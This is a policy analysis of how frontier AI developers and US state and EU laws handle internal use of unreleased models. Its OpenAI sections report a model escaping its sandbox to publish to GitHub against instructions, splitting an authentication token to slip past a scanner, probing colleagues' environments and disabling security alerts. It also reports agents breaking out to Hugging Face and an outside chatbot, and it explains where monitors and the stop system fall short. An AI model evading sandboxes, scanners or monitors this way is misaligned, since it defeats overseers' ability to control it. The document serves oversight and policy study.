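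Anthropic is most concerned about a much more extreme case, in which gains compound into the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale within a year, according to the August risk report as quoted by Mowshowitz. It regards a doubling of pace as only a possible early warning of this. If k were 1.5, the interval between doublings would shrink quickly, so the warning might leave little time to act. Anthropic thinks the most likely near-term future is compounding gains with people still in charge, and considers a stall unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off yet.

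### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast in which danger builds up through internal use. Stix and colleagues cite it for the expectation that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by June 2027.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds its models mainly to automate its own research. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides that a model called Agent-2 is too dangerous to release and keeps it for internal use, where it triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. China steals Agent-2's weights the following month. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, but its algorithms improve only about four times faster than they would without AI, because programming is no longer the bottleneck. By September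 the company has Agent-4, which pursues its own goals while working on its successor. The public learns of the problem through a leak. In one ending the company races on and humanity loses control, and in the other the company slows down.

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its promise about Agent-2, but most of the danger develops anyway. The scenario isn't necessarily likely, since it requires rapid automation, poor security and a model that hides its aims, all within a few years. It is useful because it gives dates and sizes for a process that people usually describe vaguely, so readers can check it.

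In early 2026, the AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and found most of the others on schedule. At that pace, events that the scenario places in September 2027, 29 months after publication, would take about 45 months and happen around the end of 2028. But AI 2027 predicted that the pace would rise as models took over more of the research, mostly after 2025. The early shortfall is a reason to expect the events later, but only a weak test of whether using models for research will accelerate progress.

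## Check the company's own rules for internal use

Defenders of the developers can reply that the large companies cover all of this in their published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that many of these policies share, including one to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company has the right safeguards in place. But OpenAI first built its review process around product launches, so the existence of a framework doesn't show that it covers a company's own staff. Five questions help to find out:

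1. Does a rule apply before internal use begins? A review before the public launch may come months after employees have started working with the model.
2. What triggers the rule? It could be a test score, the start of wide use, or somebody's judgement.
3. Who decides? The people who approve internal use may also run the research that the model would speed up.
4. Who outside the company can check, and can they publish a finding that the company dislikes?
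5. What happened when a model misbehaved or a safeguard failed?

The company's record deserves the most weight, since anyone can write a strict rule.

### Five developers compared

Google DeepMind already reviewed the safety case for certain highly capable models before external launches. The September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, if Meta judged a model's risk "high", it would not release the model and would limit access to a core research team. If it judged the risk "critical", it would stop development.

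Meta's rule combines a promise not to release a model with a limit on its internal use. But the core research team that keeps access is also the group most likely to use the model to build its successor, so the limit does more to prevent misuse by staff than to prevent a faster AI race. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, defined several limits as test scores, such as a maximum rate of lying on an honesty benchmark. It is less clear what those limits meant for xAI's own employees.

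| Developer | Rule before internal use | Trigger | Who decides | Outside check in 2026 | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety review, as described in November 2026 | A frontier model leaving the research stage | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | METR, then four embedded assessors | Suspended one model's internal use and paused some training twice |
| Anthropic | 24-hour review of Mythos Preview | Wide use by staff | Anthropic | METR and reviewers of its risk reports | Filters missing on contractors' chats for eleven months |
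| Google DeepMind | Safety review (2025 version) | Large-scale use of a model able to automate AI research | Google | METR | Unclear |
| Meta | Access limited to a core team (2025 version) | "High" risk | Meta | METR | Unclear |
| xAI | Unclear (2025 version) | Mostly test scores | xAI | Not part of METR's assessment | Unclear |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and OpenAI began rewriting its own, so the 2025 rules from Google, Meta and xAI may also have changed. Anyone relying on one of them should check the current version.

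### What OpenAI's 2025 framework covered

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counted as "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could introduce new ones. OpenAI required adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well.

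OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applied its Critical rule "irrespective of deployment plans", so even a model that OpenAI never intended to release would have needed safeguards. The High rule depended on what counted as deployment, which included agents used only inside the company if they were significant and substantially advanced the frontier of capability. The written rules therefore covered internal use, but OpenAI decided which agents were significant enough.

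The bigger gap was that the High and Critical requirements applied only to the tracked capabilities. OpenAI put several other dangers into "research categories", for which it was still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. These included long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model that was no better at hacking than its predecessors, but far more inclined to work around its restrictions, might not have triggered either set of requirements.

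An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

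In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Under the new document, risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment, which allows early checks but does not require them.

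The Critical rule led OpenAI to restrict its internal work on Astra on 7 August 2026. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The long-horizon model

By then, OpenAI had already faced a case that its existing tests missed. In spring 2026 it gave limited internal access to a model trained to work alone for long periods. In May it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what else the model did.

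In one incident, an AI model found an improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing website. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

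OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The result was harmless and arguably useful, but an unreleased model had published something against instructions, and OpenAI could not take it back.

In another incident, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. It stated in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

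OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence does something nobody would have approved. It suspended internal access, then built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been bad at. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

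The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included a failed attempt to log in to other employees' computing environments without good reason, and a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. "Low severity" seems a somewhat generous label for these two, although neither did any reported damage.

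The monitor also has a weakness. When it pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false, but the user may be the person who most wants the result. OpenAI also kept adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That is sensible, but it makes it important to know how many real problems the monitor catches as it becomes less sensitive.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about these events. Transformer reported that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident. Outsiders therefore could not comment on the suspension, the changes or the decision to resume before access resumed. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards afterward, but no one outside the company could check.

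The case still supports the view that a developer will restrain itself. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, and the company gave something up by doing so. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called it a good sign that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this somewhat slowed its own progress. Limiting access also helped, because problems showed up before more of the staff had the model, but it did not keep those problems inside the company.

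### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped more than one model after the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened isolation, network access and permissions in its research systems. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's account of the path to Astra's release.

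The next pause started with a much smaller breach. On 20 September an agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, and the run stopped about two and a half hours after that.

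Most of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the problem. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company's explanation that the run had failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone eventually shut the run down by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed with the models disconnected from the internet.

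OpenAI's response had improved since the summer. Before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff let the test continue despite an alert. In September, staff stopped a run within three hours, and the company halted its most advanced work because of a question to a chatbot. The strong reaction to a minor breach is a good sign, but isolation had failed again about a month after the company announced tighter controls.

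### OpenAI's rules in November 2026

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from one stage to the next. This rule applies to internal use whether or not OpenAI plans a product.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three layers of isolation: a sandbox with restricted permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer it runs on, and a barrier around the whole cluster. OpenAI tests this setup by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the monitor alerts security staff and the work stops automatically.

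According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI gives three reasons for its strict controls at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, such as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. And training involves a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually.

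In internal deployment, a model leaves the isolated environment and employees start using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet, Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how it behaves in replays of past coding sessions. It applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in its public products. By default, an automatic reviewer checks coding agents' risky actions, and monitors cover all use of frontier models.

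At this point OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends. But the company says that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. This approach therefore depends heavily on whether the tests between the two stages can show that the model has become trustworthy.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may recognise a test and behave as it thinks the evaluator wants, and that monitors may miss misbehaviour in real work. Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. In one study, models that thought a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better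 in the tests also tended to do better in practice, so the tests are useful for comparing models.

Internal use produces failures that are hard to anticipate. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A test for deliberate deception might not have caught this mistake.

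OpenAI also wants to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents. This is useful because someone has to write down why a job is safe. But six weeks is a short time to reach a nuclear regulator's standard, so the name "safety case" alone shouldn't inspire much confidence.

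IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases but make progress safer. The company also says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

### How OpenAI's stop system works

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which can cut off a research job's access to a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

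1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses to produce any more output for it.

The researcher's code may keep running, but it can no longer use the model. This is a good design because OpenAI's research code changes constantly, and stopping doesn't depend on every program quitting when instructed. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. That arrangement already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and the company planned to extend it to other work within days.

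Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores earlier permissions to avoid checking every request anew. OpenAI's *Control Room* measures the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". In September, both making that decision and carrying it out were slow, and the new system speeds up only carrying it out. If staff again argued for two hours about whether to stop, the 35 seconds would start only after they had finished.

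Even 35 seconds can be long on a large job, since 10,000 agents working until the cut-off would do about 97 hours of combined work. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, so it would not have recalled the GitHub post. Nor would it stop someone running stolen weights elsewhere.

The 35-second limit covers research jobs. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, so the figure doesn't show how quickly it could cut off a model that employees use through ChatGPT. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number of false alarms.

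### Anthropic's reports and its weaker promise to pause

Anthropic has moved towards regular reporting and away from firm commitments to stop. Bowman and colleagues' 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed. It contains an unusually detailed argument about what those models might do inside a company, but the models did not have to pass this assessment before staff could use them.

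Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes regular risk reports and its plans for improving safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

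The usual argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. That argument has some force when the danger is that someone will build a harmful model, but much less when the danger comes from the company's own use. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether its developer is ahead of its competitors or behind them. For that kind of harm, Anthropic's condition about competitors weakens the promise without making anyone safer.

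Anthropic began wide internal use of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, after its 24-hour review. Many developers' older rules did not require checking a model before most staff started using it. But a 24-hour review is too short to watch a model complete a task that takes two days. OpenAI found its long-horizon model's failures during extended work that its existing tests did not reproduce.

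In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters had been missing on contractors' conversations. Someone who had read the company's rule, and even its February risk report, would have come away with the wrong picture. The reports are still useful, because the later one corrected the earlier one. But an outsider judging any framework can't assume that a published safeguard is switched on everywhere.

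Anthropic has also stopped some work, even without its old pledge. After finding its models' break-ins, it halted its external cyber evaluations, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But it no longer offers a commitment that outsiders could hold it to when pausing would be expensive.

### "We would stop using it internally too"

These cases are a fair test of the claim that a developer would stop using a dangerous model as well as withhold it. OpenAI suspended the long-horizon model, halted training twice and restricted Astra, and Anthropic paused part of its testing and training. Companies have therefore interrupted their own research for safety reasons.

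But most of the stops came after something had gone wrong. The long-horizon model had already posted to GitHub, and the agents had already broken into Hugging Face. The restriction on Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI acted on early evidence about the model's abilities. A company also has to notice a problem before it can stop, and the developers were slow to notice the Medicare breach and the missing filters.

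The stops were also brief. One of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and the company itself decided when it had fixed enough to continue. That may well have been the right decision each time. But "would stop using it" suggests that the company would stop for good, and the long-horizon model came back with better safeguards within a couple of months. The restriction on Astra mostly moved work to other models.

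Stopping internal use may also get harder. A developer can do without one model for two weeks while people still do most of the work and an older model can fill in. If models come to run most of the research, halting internal use completely would leave much of the company idle, and its managers would need stronger evidence before ordering it.

Based on evidence from 2026, it is reasonable to expect a developer to suspend a model after noticing serious misbehaviour and restore it after making changes. This makes a known problem less likely to continue for long, but it does much less about the first serious incident and nothing about misbehaviour the company never detects.

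### METR's assessment of internal models

Outsiders rarely get to examine a model before its release, let alone one that its developer may never release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast research was progressing.

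METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies and isn't tied to product launches, so it suits withheld models well. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

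METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to detect it and shut it down. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. In July, four months after the assessment ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The cases differ because OpenAI had started those agents itself, but the attack makes METR's warning look reasonable.

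The companies kept some control over the process. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and the public might never have known. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected these choices.

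However, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to their comments. It calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required approval for some reports. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its current finding covers only the agents of February and March, which were weaker than those in use by November.

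### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who visits a company once sees only how it operates at that time. In September 2026, leaders of several companies backed having independent evaluators work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was the first to pledge this, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

Nine days later, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommends that assessments start with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal agents, which permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It also calls for the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

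OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company also linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
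| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

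OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the assessors see material that outsiders normally can't, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The arrangement still falls short of what Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read the company's Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and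 that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz worries that staff will be reluctant to talk anyway, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

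Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for anyone relying on a safety framework. An evaluator could conclude that a model's tests are good without finding out whether managers waited for the results before giving staff access. Transluce is also banned from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public would learn least about the models that OpenAI never intends to release.

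## Check what the law requires for internal use

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Laws are harder to change, and a government can enforce them. But most rules for frontier AI are modeled on ordinary product rules, which apply once a company sells something. Anyone judging an assurance about a withheld model therefore has to check which duties apply without a sale.

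The quickest check is to see how the law defines "deploy". If deploying a model means giving it to someone outside the company, none of the duties attached to deployment apply to a model the company withholds. The company still has to meet any duties that mention internal use or cover development in general.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for the third party to evaluate it. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense, because more than 40 organisations used it on their own software. It did not deploy Model 2, the unreleased model its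 staff used heavily, so the law did not require a transparency report for it.

SB 53 does have three provisions on internal use, all for large developers:

- The company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". This includes the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".
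- The company must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for California's Office of Emergency Services. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.

The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders.

The law covers a developer once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd test for internal use, because a company that withheld every model and sold nothing would fall below the threshold, however powerful its models, unless its affiliates earned enough.

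The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so internal use counts. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An agent that attacked a power grid could meet this definition. Using models to race ahead in AI research or to gather political power would not meet it unless the result was such an incident.

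Few people see the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain them through California's public records law. The state may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Transformer reports that a single science advisor reviews the summaries, and that an earlier version of the bill would have made them public. Lawmakers dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies.

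The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to file these summaries. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company can be penalized for failing to file a required document, making a materially false statement, or breaking its own framework. The last of these matters most, because a company that promised in its framework to review a model before internal use would break the law by skipping the review.

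Developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak one and following it. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that there is "nothing requiring those safety practices to meet any minimum bar for quality". The Office of Emergency Services also cannot order a company to stop using a model.

SB 53 also has special whistleblower protections, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who saw a withheld model misbehave during ordinary coding work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

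### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 (accounts differ) |
| Regular reports on internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services | To an office in the Department of Financial Services | Unclear |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
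| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $3 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the act as requiring frameworks to address "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", which is California's wording. The act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

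Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared California's and New York's AI laws in January, before New York's final amendment. They noted that New York gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives 15 days. New York also required large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, but its law covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it had no whistleblower protections.

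The most important difference may be that New York's new office can write regulations, a power it has not yet used. Transformer notes that these regulations could specify what companies must put in their reports. That would answer part of Woodside's complaint. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general. The penalties in the table come from a secondary account, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, so anyone relying on them should check the statute.

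LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois law as requiring frameworks to address "risks from internal use of frontier models". Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must review their assessments and safeguards before "significant internal use", according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Cooley says the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of it takes effect a year earlier and only the audits start in 2028. The penalty figure comes from the local broadcaster Rewind 93.5, which reported on the bill as lawmakers passed it.

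Illinois requires a company to hire an outside auditor for an annual audit, its main advance over California and New York. Those states only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with its framework or materially deviated from it.

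An auditor could check whether the company completed its review of a withheld model before staff started using it. None of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 has that task. But an Illinois auditor will not judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company could get a clean report for keeping a weak promise.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. California's statute already requires one.

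### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Only SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Any one of these events qualifies:

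1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

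Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the break-in, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. It arguably does, because OpenAI's agents used a message board that the company had not authorised, and the test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not merely escaped from their test, and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

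Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law and policy, thought the break-in would "(seemingly)" not qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Transformer quotes Arnold's complaint that lawmakers set the bar so high that "almost nothing qualifies". IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's clause on deception has the same limits. Arnold's reading is probably right, although no court has tested it.

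The long-horizon model that OpenAI suspended in the spring is a better candidate, because it deliberately disguised an authentication token to get past a scanner. That looks much more like deceiving a developer to avoid its controls. But OpenAI would still have been the first to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if it had decided that the behaviour did not, it would not have had to file anything.

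If a foreign intelligence service copied a withheld model, the clause on weights would require the developer to report the theft only if someone died or was injured as a result. By then, it might be too late to do much about the theft. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also counts property damage, but it protects employees who speak up and doesn't require the company to report.

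### The federal bill and the White House accord

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights. These powers go much further than the state laws. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could ignore the bill for years while using a powerful model internally. The department would have to know about the model before it could request anything, and the ban would not affect a company with no plans to release it.

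The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would not break the law. The accord may still lead to more outside scrutiny, since OpenAI tied its agreements with outside assessors to it. An outsider can treat the accord as a statement of what companies say they will do, like a safety framework, but not as a legal safeguard.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that never goes on sale?

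The EU AI Act does not state whether it covers internal use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. It applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". If an American developer gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent, it has arguably put a system into service. The Act also applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority. It can also apply when the system runs abroad and people in the EU use its output, for example when a withheld model in California writes research code for engineers in Dublin.

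It is harder to show that the Act covers models themselves, because it applies to a general-purpose model only once a company has placed it on the market. Pistillo relies mainly on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools to do most useful work, so this would cover nearly every model that does much work inside a company. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

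The obvious objection is that a model outsiders can't get is not on the market in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The company could also rely on Recital 97, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. Under that recital, the duties for models don't apply if the company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. This could exempt a model that only helps the finance department. It is a weaker defence for a model like Model 2, which writes the company's code and generates training data, because the company would have to argue that those jobs are not essential to the products it sells.

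The Act also has two research exemptions, one of which, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service or on the market. Pistillo reads this as covering work on a model before its first real use, so the exemption would end when staff started relying on the model. But most of the 2026 break-ins happened before that point. If a company only ever tested a research model, it could argue that the Act never applied, even if the model broke into someone else's computers.

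Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company that uses a model only to automate AI research might claim this exemption. Pistillo thinks this claim would usually fail, because recital 25 separates scientific research from research aimed at products, and product research comes under the Act once the system is in service.

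He bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production in a pilot plant as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train in a laboratory to study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes the next training run more efficient would not.

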